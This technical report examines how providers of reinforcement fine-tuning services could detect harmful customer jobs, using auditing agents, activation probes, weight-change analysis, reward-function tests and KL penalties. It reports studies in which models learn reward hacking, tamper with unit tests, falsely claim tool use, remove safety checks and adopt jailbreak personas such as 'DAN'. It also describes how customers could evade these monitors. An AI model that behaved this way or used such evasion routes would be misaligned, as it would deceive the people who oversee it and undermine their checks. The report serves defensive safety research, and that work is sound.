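Thinking Machines receives the text and the advantages, and could use them to reconstruct part of the customer's grading rule. The inferences below follow from how the interface works, and Thinking Machines does not report making any of them.

Without a KL penalty, the customer's program subtracts the same average from every reward in a group, which preserves the differences between them. Thinking Machines could tell that A and D scored equally, that B scored 0.25 less and that C scored 1.0 less. It could not tell how high the scores were, since rewards of 2, 1.75, 1 and 2 would produce the same advantages. If it knew that the scale ran from 0 to 1, it could work out all four rewards, because a difference of 1.0 would mean that A scored 1 and C scored 0.

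The customer doesn't have to send every answer back for training. If the customer's program requests eight answers and never trains on them, they probably all had the same score, but the host couldn't tell from this alone whether they were all right or all wrong.

No field in a training request contains the **KL coefficient**, β, but the host could sometimes calculate it. In the version of D where two tokens account for the drift, those tokens have an advantage of −0.17 and the rest have +0.33. The reward is the same for the whole answer, so the difference of 0.50 must come from another adjustment. Thinking Machines hosts both models and could calculate that the tokens' log-ratios differ by 1.0, which implies that β is 0.5. This works only if Thinking Machines guesses the right reference model and the customer has made no other adjustments to individual tokens.

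If the customer applies the penalty to whole answers, the host can't tell from a single group whether there is a penalty. At β = 0.1, the four advantages are +0.35, +0.10, −0.65 and +0.20. The host would receive the same numbers if there were no penalty and the grader had given answer D a score of 0.85.

When a customer uses their own loss function, Thinking Machines receives only a derivative for each token. If the custom loss copies the importance-sampling loss and the current model generated the answers, each derivative is the advantage with its sign reversed. The company then learns as much as it would from the built-in loss. The same applies to Fireworks AI.

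Over many questions, Thinking Machines could infer which label the customer wants for each one. It could also tell that the explanation matters, because A and B have the same label but different advantages. With enough examples, it could train a model to predict the advantages from the text, which would give it a rough copy of the grader.

*IR³* (2026) uses a related method, inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward from a model's behavior. It separates the estimated reward into a legitimate part and a part that reflects reward hacking, then retrains the model to remove the hacking. Thinking Machines would have an easier starting point because it receives a number for each answer. But it would need to know what the customer intended before it could call part of a reward a hack.

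In the Copernicus task, the text and advantages don't show that D is false. The company's policy appears only in the judge's instructions, so if the judge runs elsewhere, Thinking Machines sees two confident explanations with the same advantage and has nothing to check them against. It would receive the same data if the judge had wrongly accepted D, if the policy really did mention ISO 27001, or if the customer wanted the model to lie about the company's security. OpenAI had the policy in the job request and could have compared D with it.

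## Experiments in auditing customers' fine-tuning jobs

A provider that holds a customer's data, grader or trained model still has to recognize the rare harmful job among many ordinary ones. Researchers have tried this with an AI agent that investigates the whole job, with monitors that read the model's internal state, and with comparisons of the weights before and after training. Nearly all of these experiments cover supervised fine-tuning, where the customer uploads the answers the model will imitate. A reinforcement job has no uploaded answers to inspect. The first test of a defense that examines the customer's reward function dates from November 2026.

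### An agent that investigates the job

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether a fine-tuning job was harmful. Schulman worked at Thinking Machines, which launched Tinker the same month the paper appeared.

The agent gets the training dataset and the model before and after training. It can use its tools in any order:

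- open individual training examples
- get a summary of the whole dataset from a smaller model
- put the same question to both models and compare their answers
- run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and count how many the model fulfills
- adapt that benchmark to patterns it has noticed in the dataset
- write and run Python code

After about 20 turns, the auditing agent gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains its reasons. The provider chooses a threshold and holds back any model whose score reaches it.

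Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful jobs of different kinds and five harmless ones, all of which they ran through OpenAI's service. The harmless jobs included general instructions, protein data and texts in Kashmiri. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, and the study covers more than 1,400 audits. The researchers also confirm that per-sample filters, which check each training example separately, miss some harmful jobs.

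With all its tools, the agent flagged the job in 56.2 percent of its audits of harmful jobs, at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of its audits of harmless ones. It caught each of the eight kinds of harmful job at least some of the time. The table shows how the result depended on the tools. The last column, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

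| What the agent could use | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Examples and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Examples, questions, standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Examples, questions, adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
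| The same, with dataset summary | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same, with summary and Python | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The training examples were the agent's most useful input. Questions alone achieved almost nothing, because several of the harmful models behaved normally unless a request had particular features, which the agent could learn only from the dataset. The standard benchmark had the same weakness, and adapting it to the dataset helped.

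The 56.2 percent detection rate with every tool available could change greatly with a single audit. Each row rests on 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate means one false alarm. If the provider tolerates none, detection falls to 6.2 percent. The oddly low 4.2 percent in the second-to-last row probably has the same cause, since the last two rows are almost equal at 5 percent false alarms. The 5 percent column is therefore a better guide to which tools matter. Python helped the agent encode and decode text, but the agent sometimes used it only to pick random line numbers or write down its thoughts.

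The 100 audits also cover only five different harmless jobs, far fewer than a provider would see. Even a true false-alarm rate of 1 percent could waste much of reviewers' time. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were harmful, the agent would catch about six of them and flag about 100 harmless ones, so only about one in 18 flagged jobs would be harmful.

Some false alarms had a reasonable basis. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very coherent or helpful. Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and a capable auditor will find such weaknesses. Whether flagging such a model should count as an error depends on whether the provider wants to catch malicious customers or unsafe models.

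In another test, ten agents audited each job using only the training examples and questions to the models. An eleventh agent read their reports, could investigate further, and gave the final score. Repeating the audit this way raised the detection rate with no false alarms from 5.6 to 49.4 percent. A single audit with these two tools cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the training, so ten or so audits would add about a tenth to the cost of a job.

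Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent with misleading training data and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. They also acknowledge that attackers could still often evade the agent.

### Monitors that read activations

The auditing agent works from text, but a company that runs the model can also read its activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) tested whether these activations reveal harmful requests written in cipher.

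Their monitor is a linear probe, which computes a score between 0 and 1 from a weighted sum of one layer's activations at the last token of a request. The provider can reject requests that score above a threshold and send those in a middle range for review. Unlike the auditing agent, which assesses the training job as a whole, the probe assesses each request to the finished model.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on each of their datasets. They trained one probe on activations from several of the resulting models, both harmful and harmless, so that it would learn signals that persist across different kinds of fine-tuning. They then tested it on models and ciphers left out of its training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each monitor detected, with the lowest and highest result in each group.

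| Monitor | Four ciphers used to train the probe | Three other ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0–0.2% |
| Separate Claude model | 45.8–100% | 80.7–100% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 87.4–99.9% | 88.5–99.7% |
| Activation probe | 100% | 96.8–99.5% |

The probe generalized well to ciphers and fine-tuning jobs it had not seen in training. Its weakest result, 96.8 percent, was on a new cipher from a family it had seen in training, and it caught 99.5 percent of requests in a cipher from a new family. On three unseen harmless fine-tuning jobs, it classified at least 99.6 percent of the test requests correctly. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers, but adding a single cipher family to the training data improved it greatly.

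The test does not show what the probe had learned. Every request to the harmful models was harmful, so a monitor that flagged all enciphered text would have scored perfectly on that part. A provider might be willing to block such text anyway, but the result is weaker evidence that the probe can recognize harm in other forms. Youstra and colleagues also did not test the probe against attackers who adapt to it.

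Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that probes often deteriorate when the model changes. Duan trained probes on two original models and applied them unchanged to modified versions. After LoRA fine-tuning, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 percent of cases and ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable, in about 14 percent. Across all the updates, including ones that only compressed the model, large drops were more common for probes for private information (57 percent of cases) than for probes for harmful requests (36 percent) or probes related to refusals (8 percent).

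The two studies are compatible, because Duan trained probes only on the original model, while Youstra and colleagues trained theirs across many fine-tuned versions. Duan also found that realigning the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's restored the probe in all 111 cases that needed repair, without newly labeled data. A managed service could do this once, when training ends. On Tinker the weights change with every update, so Thinking Machines would have to decide how often to repeat the realignment.

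Neither study includes a model trained with reinforcement learning, nor does *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), although its subject is reward hacking. Its researchers trained a monitor on two versions of a model, one fine-tuned only on examples of reward hacking and one fine-tuned without any. They then tested it on versions for which such examples made up between 5 and 90 percent of the fine-tuning data. These models learned to hack by imitating examples, and it is unclear whether hacking that a model discovers through rewards looks the same internally.

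### Evidence in the weights

An audit of the weights alone needs neither the training data nor any conversation with the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, developed such a method, called TRACE. The auditor first trains several copies of the base model on purely harmful examples and others on purely harmless ones, and records the average weight change for each group. The auditor then approximates the weight change in the customer's model as a mixture of the two:

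customer's change ≈ a × harmful average + b × harmless average

risk score = a / (a + b)

Coefficients of 0.3 and 0.9, for example, give a score of 0.25. The score rises with the share of harmful training data but is not an estimate of it. In tests on four models with seven or eight billion parameters, the score ranked checkpoints almost perfectly by that share.

TRACE separated harmful from harmless checkpoints with an average AUC between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the test. It also distinguished models trained to fulfill harmful requests from models trained to refuse the same requests, so it detects more than the topic of the data. Four to eight reference runs of each kind worked nearly as well as sixteen, which is practical for a host with a limited list of base models.

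The method did badly on models that misbehave only in response to a secret trigger, a kind of harm that the reference runs didn't cover. Its AUC for these models was 0.23, so it tended to rank them as safer than harmless ones. Adding suitable reference runs raised the AUC to 0.72.

Bao and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Their method might transfer to it, since references from LoRA training also ranked fully fine-tuned models well, even though the two kinds of training had moved the weights in almost unrelated directions in three of the four base models. But both sets of models had learned from example answers, so this result doesn't test transfer to reinforcement learning.

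A provider can also check a model repeatedly during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas, on 312 checkpoints from 24 runs. Overall, one version of the monitor missed 6 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 3 percent of the safe ones, but its accuracy varied widely between models. For Qwen, it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints. A simpler version missed all eight for Qwen and flagged all 45 safe checkpoints for Mistral. Its AUC was above 0.99 for both models, meaning it ranked the checkpoints almost perfectly, but it applied the wrong threshold. A provider would therefore have to calibrate such a monitor for each model it offers.

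*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recommends that fine-tuning services add automatic checks of this kind, so that training can stop before a model's behavior deteriorates. In its experiments with medical data, 11 of 12 models had a safe stopping point. By that point, however, training had achieved on average only 39 percent of its eventual reduction in loss. An honest customer whose job stopped at the first warning would lose much of what they had paid for.

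### What remains to audit in a reinforcement job

Defenses that work against harmful supervised training can fail against reinforcement learning. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model resistant to harmful retraining. Existing defenses, mostly designed for supervised training, lowered the harmfulness of models retrained by reinforcement learning by only 6.4 percent on average. The paper's own method lowered it by 52.4 percent by making the model's answers to harmful requests more uniform, so that reinforcement learning has few differences between answers to reward. These defenses are applied before anyone retrains the model, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about audits.

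The table shows which of the inputs from the supervised experiments a provider would still have.

| Audit input | Managed reinforcement job | Training-primitive API |
|---|---|---|
| Target answers | None, apart from any reference values for the grader | None; the provider receives sampled answers in batches |
| What the customer rewards | The grader, or at least its scores | Advantages only |
| Model before and after training | Yes | Yes, for every version on the provider's servers |
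| Weight changes | Yes | Yes |
| Activations | During training and later use | During training and use on the platform, but not after a download |

Losing the dataset matters most because the auditing agent depended on it so heavily. If nothing replaced it, the closest results would be the detection rates of 1.4 percent with questions alone and 19.4 percent with the standard benchmark alone, both at a 1 percent false alarm rate.

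However, a provider can build a substitute. Answers with a positive advantage play much the same role as the examples in a supervised dataset. Low-scoring answers also show what the customer wants the model to avoid, which a supervised dataset does not. An agent could read a selection of both, form a hypothesis about the job and test it on the model before and after training. Nobody has published a test of this approach.

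At the rate in OpenAI's sample log, a 20-step job would produce about 10,000 answers and 34 million tokens, most of them reasoning. An agent could read only a small part of this output, so the provider would have to select from it or summarize it.

The training answers would have been better evidence for an audit than the validation records in OpenAI's Evals product, which were convenient but came from questions the customer chose. On Amazon's Bedrock, the audit would have to happen before the job ends or soon after, because AWS promises not to keep the training data afterwards.

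*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how its developers used stored answers and scores to audit their own reinforcement runs. They ran an audit every one to three days, with between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts per round across 147 training environments. Their software searched for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files, and for large groups of attempts with exactly the same score, which usually meant that the model could earn that score with a constant answer. For the three best attempts in each environment, the developers reconstructed the finished work and checked what it did.

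OpenAI had the records for most of these checks, and Amazon has many of them. But the Avalon-M1 developers knew the purpose of the tasks they were auditing, while a provider has to infer what the customer wants. Thinking Machines could also search the text for suspicious actions, but it couldn't reliably find groups with the same score, because the same reward produces different advantages in different groups.

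An auditor of a Tinker job could treat the text and advantages that Thinking Machines receives as a dataset of weighted examples, but the data arrives in pieces and doesn't include the customer's grading instructions.

Audits are also harder to time on Tinker than on a managed service. A managed service can audit the model after training and before release, which is when OpenAI ran its own safety tests. Tinker has no such period because customers can use the model after any update and download any checkpoint. Thinking Machines could audit at regular intervals or before each download. At $1 per audit, checking 50 checkpoints would cost as much as training gpt-oss-20B on 125 million tokens, so auditing a small run could cost more than training it.

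### Testing the customer's reward function

Little has been published on auditing customers' reinforcement fine-tuning jobs. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) covers the reverse problem, how outsiders can check whether a provider has used their documents in reinforcement training. In *Bait* (2026), Huang, Balashankar and colleagues report the most direct test of a provider's defense. They first confirmed on Tinker that a harmful reward can undo a model's safety training, then tested a way for the provider to detect such rewards.

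In their method, the provider adds some openly harmful answers, written by another model, to the answers it sends to the customer's reward function. It then compares the average rewards:

reward divergence = average reward of the harmful test answers − average reward of the model's own answers

A positive result means the reward function prefers harmful answers. In that case, the provider reverses the rewards, so training pushes the model away from what the customer wanted.

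In the Copernicus example, the four answers had an average reward of 0.6875. A normal grader would give dangerous instructions a reward of 0, so the divergence (their reward minus that average) would be −0.6875 and training would continue unchanged. A grader that gave them 1.0 would produce a divergence of +0.3125 and trigger the defense.

Huang and colleagues report that the sign of the divergence reliably identifies harmful reward functions and that models can still learn from harmless ones. They also tested the method against a customer who knows about it and tries to give the test answers low rewards. This customer mistakenly marks down some of the model's own answers, which disrupts the harmful training and limits the share of missed detections to about 30 percent.

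The method finds only the kinds of harm that the test answers represent. To catch a grader that rewards false statements about Copernicus's security, the provider would need test answers containing such statements, and so would have to know the policy. A grader written carelessly but in good faith could also cause a false alarm. For instance, a grader that rewards length could score a long harmful answer above a short correct one. Reversing the rewards would then train the customer's model in the wrong direction. Pausing the job for review would be safer but slower.

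The researchers' reward function on Tinker scored only final answers, but the model's reasoning also changed from refusing harmful requests to planning how to fulfill them. A provider that can read the reasoning may therefore find evidence of harmful training in it, even when the grader doesn't score it.

The method suits managed services best. Amazon could add test answers to the ones Bedrock already sends to the customer's function. OpenAI had the complete grader and could have tested it before training began.

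Huang and colleagues based their assumptions on Tinker's software, including that customers can't change how the model generates answers or how training updates it. That is true of a customer who runs Thinking Machines' example code unchanged, but not of one who writes their own training loop. To use the method on a customer with their own loop, Thinking Machines would have to return text from `sample` that the model had not written, and then check which advantage, if any, the customer gave it. Honest customers, including researchers who use Tinker to measure how a model behaves, would receive false data.

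## Whether a KL penalty set by the provider keeps a model safe

Audits are meant to identify harmful jobs. A provider could instead apply the same safeguard to every job, without judging the customer's purpose. The KL penalty is an obvious candidate because a managed service can build it into training and prevent the customer from turning it off. The evidence for it comes mostly from supervised fine-tuning, where a fairly strong penalty prevented most of one serious side effect but also kept the model from learning some harmless tasks. Whether it protects a model during reinforcement fine-tuning is largely untested.

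### Bad rewards with broad effects

The side effect is emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior spreads beyond the narrow subject of the training. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

OpenAI researchers produced the same effect with rewards alone. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model o3-mini with an internal version of OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service. They wrote 6,000 synthetic prompts covering code, health, law and car maintenance. Another OpenAI model, o1, graded the responses, with instructions to reward insecure code or inaccurate advice. In comparison runs, it rewarded secure code and accurate advice.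 The researchers then asked the trained models 44 questions designed to bring out misaligned behavior, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malice toward humans or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Before training, o3-mini gave no such answers, and the models rewarded for good answers never did. In several of the four subjects, the models rewarded for bad answers became more misaligned as training went on. They also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues reported results from the last checkpoint that still gave mostly sensible answers. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. OpenAI's customers trained a model that had received safety training, which probably reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

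Wang and colleagues conclude that, since the grader gave only a number for each answer, broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. Harmless-looking questions and a bad grader can therefore be enough to produce a broadly harmful model. The reversed Copernicus grader, which rewards wrong answers about a company's security, could have a similar effect. If it did, OpenAI's 13 final tests would have some chance of catching the model, because the harm would spread beyond false statements about one company.

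Customers with good intentions can cause a milder version of the problem. Wang and colleagues also studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tasks because its grader didn't detect changes to the unit tests. By the end of training, it cheated about 80 percent of the time. It still scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it more often claimed to have used tools it didn't have and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of a goal. A model trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader improved on both measures.

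### Signs visible to whoever runs the model

Some of the misaligned models showed their misalignment in their reasoning. The original o3-mini often stated there that it was answering as ChatGPT. After training on bad rewards, the models sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN", which users have long invoked to get around ChatGPT's rules. OpenAI could have searched for such names on its own service, but a customer on Tinker could train the model to stop mentioning the character.

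Wang and colleagues found a second sign in the model's activations, this time in GPT-4o after supervised fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many with a recognizable theme. One feature activates on toxic speech from morally questionable characters. The change in its average activation after fine-tuning perfectly separated the misaligned models in the experiment from the others. Strengthening the feature made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in a misaligned one.

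This feature can also give early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the behavioral test detected misaligned answers only when the bad share reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. This was a fairly easy test of early warning, though, because the researchers already knew what kind of misbehavior they were looking for and the fine-tuning was brief.

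The method also seems to work on the kind of models Tinker and Amazon offer. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters grew stronger, while safety-related features grew weaker. Tinker's customers would find it harder to hide these changes than to remove signs of misalignment from the model's reasoning, because they have no access to the activations.

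### Five safeguards during training

Noticing a misaligned model after training still leaves the provider with an angry customer and a wasted run. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested five measures that a fine-tuning provider could apply during training to prevent the problem:

- **KL penalty.** The provider adds λ × KL divergence from the original model to the training loss. With LoRA this needs no second copy of the model, because the provider can switch the adapter off and run the same text through the original weights.
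- **Feature distance.** The provider charges for changes in the model's internal activations, at every fifth layer.
- **Persona vector.** During training, the provider adds an "evil" direction to the activations. The bad data then creates less pressure on the weights to move that way, and the provider removes the vector afterwards.
- **Inoculation prompt.** The training instructions tell the model that it is an evil assistant, so that it associates the bad answers with that instruction.
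- **Safe data.** The provider mixes ordinary helpful answers into the customer's dataset.

For the last measure, the researchers compared a random selection of safe examples with a more careful one. They scored each candidate roughly as follows, where a model's loss is high if it finds the answer unlikely:

score = (average loss of misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / loss of the aligned model

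An answer scores high if the aligned model is likely to give it and misaligned models are much less likely to. The researchers chose the highest-scoring examples but left out refusals, because including them had made the trained models less coherent. The misaligned models used for scoring had not been trained on the customer's dataset, as would be the case for a provider taking on a new job.

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad answers in code, law, medicine or security. They then asked it both general questions and questions from the subject it was trained on. The table averages their results over the four subjects. Each result comes from a single run.

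| Safeguard | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty (λ = 0.1) | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature distance | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random safe data (5% extra) | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
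| Selected safe data (5% extra) | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90 percent of the misalignment and kept the answers coherent. Selected safe data reduced misalignment slightly more but left more of the answers incoherent. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty reduced misalignment more, cutting the misalignment rate from 30.3 percent to 2.8 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for 5 percent selected data. Adding ten times as much selected data lowered the rate to 0.3 percent.

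The researchers consider a high number in the last column good, because they want a safeguard that keeps the harm from spreading without stopping the customer's training. A provider might see it differently, because with selected safe data, the model trained on bad medical advice still gave bad medical advice about half the time. This measure protects an honest customer from an unexpected side effect but does little to stop one who wants a model that gives dangerous advice. The KL penalty roughly halved the bad answers in the trained subject, but only because it made the model learn less of everything in the dataset.

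### The cost to legitimate training

To measure that drawback, Kaczér and colleagues also trained models on three harmless tasks. The first swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. The second was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The third was grade-school math, which a smaller Qwen model learned through reinforcement learning with GRPO. The table gives the accuracy on each task. For the first task, this is the average over the three versions that changed the symbols.

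| Safeguard | Swapped symbols | Faroese | Math, by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3% | 0% | 66.3% |
| None | 34.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty (0.1) | 0.3% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Feature distance | 34.0% | 39.5% | Not tested |
| Persona vector | 35.3% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 35.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Random safe data (5%) | 33.9% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Selected safe data (5%) | 35.7% | 40.3% | Not tested |

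With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped arithmetic symbols. It had no trouble with Faroese, which is closer to a job that a real customer might submit, so the arithmetic result may exaggerate how much the penalty would hinder real jobs. But if a provider applied this penalty by default, some customers' jobs would fail completely, and if the service didn't disclose its coefficient, those customers would have no way to find out why.

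The persona vector worked well in supervised training but failed badly in reinforcement learning. This is probably because a model in reinforcement learning writes its own training answers, and this one wrote them with an evil direction added to its activations. A safeguard that passes every test in supervised training can therefore fail once the customer supplies a grader.

It is hard to find a KL coefficient that prevents misalignment without limiting what the model learns. At λ = 0.03, the seven-billion-parameter model still gave misaligned answers 10.7 percent of the time on average. At 0.3, the misalignment almost disappeared, but the model learned very little from the customer's data. In the reinforcement test, a coefficient of 0.3 removed about half of the improvement in math, and a coefficient of 1.0 left the model worse than before training. The coefficients in the two kinds of training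 aren't directly comparable, because the penalty is weighed against a different quantity in each. Even so, the default of 0.001 in Fireworks' managed service looks too small to have been chosen with emergent misalignment in mind.

The largest gap in this evidence concerns reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues measured the downsides of the safeguards in a reinforcement run, but they didn't test whether a KL penalty kept the damage from spreading when a model was rewarded for bad answers. Wang and colleagues rewarded bad answers but didn't report comparing different penalties. A provider that relied on a KL penalty in a reinforcement service would be assuming that the supervised result also holds for reinforcement learning.

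Choosing a different learning rate is unlikely to help either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports tests of 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject. None improved the model's alignment without reducing how well it learned the training data.

### Why a small KL distance can hide a large change

KL divergence is blind to the kind of change. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies, and training raises this to one reply in five. The smallest KL divergence that allows this change is:

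0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.0001) + 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.9999) ≈ 1.3

Another customer might want every reply in a harmless format that the original model uses once in a million replies. That change requires a KL divergence of at least log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats, about ten times as much as the harmful change. A KL limit high enough to allow the new format would therefore also allow the harmful change.

Researchers noticed this weakness early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warned that very small but well-targeted changes could alter a model's behavior substantially within a small KL budget. Their experiments concerned a different problem, reward models that imitate human judgment imperfectly. They let a large reward model play the part of the human, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimized a language model against the imitations. The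 true score, as given by the large model, first rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results:

true score = d × (a − b × log d), where d = √(KL divergence from the original model)

According to the formula, the true score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The constants a and b depend on the reward model, so the best distance does too. A provider that set a single limit for all customers would stop some of them too early and others too late.

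Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given distance from the original model, the true score was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping the run early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

Two years later, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if a grader occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers mistakenly scores 1,000, while ordinary answers score around 0. If the trained model gives such an answer once in 1,000 replies, its average reward rises by about 1. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006, because 999 of every 1,000 replies are unchanged. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not especially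 rare, a model can push its reward as high as it likes while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. In such cases the model may be no more useful than before training.

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward rules out this failure. The open reward models they tested showed no clear sign of heavy tails. Many graders in fine-tuning services already return a score between 0 and 1, but a provider would have to enforce such a range for customers who write their own scoring code.

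The formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty contains the reward only as reward / β. A customer who multiplies every score by ten therefore weakens the penalty as much as if the provider had cut β to a tenth. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the scaling if the provider puts the penalty in the loss, but not if the provider subtracts it from the reward before that division.

Later results are more precise but don't make the penalty look much stronger. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a new law for the setting Gao and colleagues studied, in which a reward model's accuracy depends on how much human preference data it has learned from. The law explained at least 97 percent of the variation in their experiments. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where models graded themselves and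 earned rewards for confidence, a penalty of 0.005 slowed the collapse of training only moderately.

A more selective penalty may reduce misalignment with less loss of accuracy. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies supervised training in which a student model picks up a bad trait from its teacher's answers. An ordinary KL penalty reduced misaligned answers from 29.6 to 3.6 percent, but accuracy on the task fell from 99.9 to 87.6 percent. A penalty on movement along the internal direction associated with the trait reduced misaligned answers to 6.5 percent with no loss of accuracy. Results varied a good deal between runs, and a provider would need to know in advance which trait to guard against.

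Mixing in safe data has a comparable weakness, because it can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of general questions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers like Python code, the rate rose to 25.0 percent. With 20 percent insecure code, the rate under the same formatting request was 22.3 percent.

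In another test, one fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip. Inoculation prompts left similar triggers. The researchers didn't test KL penalties, and they chose their helpful answers at random. The careful selection by Kaczér and colleagues might leave fewer triggers, but they report no separate test for triggers.

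### What happens without a penalty

Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning somewhat limits how far a model moves from the original. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO runs preserved much more of the model's performance on unrelated tests and ended closer to the original model in KL divergence.

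The explanation is that the model learns from its own answers. Training can only make more likely what the model already says sometimes, whereas an example answer written by someone else may be very far from anything it would say. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this separately from another difference between the methods, which is whether training also makes bad answers less likely. Learning from the model's own answers reduced forgetting in either case. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the model closest to the original among those that always earn the reward.

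Staying close to the original model helps an honest customer keep the model's general abilities. It offers little protection against a harmful grader, because the closest model that always satisfies such a grader is still harmful. Wang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this, since their misaligned models also came from reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* tested general knowledge and skills, but not whether the model still refused dangerous requests.

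The developers of GLM-5 and several other recent models left out the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites the recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples for tasks with rule-based rewards. The paper warns that leaving out the penalty makes reward hacking more likely when the grader is a learned reward model or a judge.

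They propose replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients. In their view, a hacked reward often resembles a narrow peak, where a small change in the answer causes a large change in the score. In one run where a model judged the answers, the gradient grew just as the model being trained began to exploit the judge and its true accuracy collapsed. Penalizing large gradients prevented this and outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments. Thinking Machines computes every gradient on its own servers, so it could watch for the same jump in a customer's run. But the size of the advantages is set by the customer, who could change the size of the gradient for innocent reasons.

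### What a provider could enforce

A provider that runs the whole loop can apply any of these measures. The provider of a training-primitive API has fewer options, but it still has some because the weights and gradients are on its machines. The right-hand column below shows what would be technically possible.

| Measure | Managed service | Training-primitive API |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Provider adds it to the reward or the loss | Host could add it to each gradient, but would have to limit the size of the customer's advantages |
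| Bounded rewards | Provider rejects or clips scores outside a range | Host never receives the rewards |
| Safe data | Provider mixes it into the training batches | Host could add gradients from its own examples before each update |
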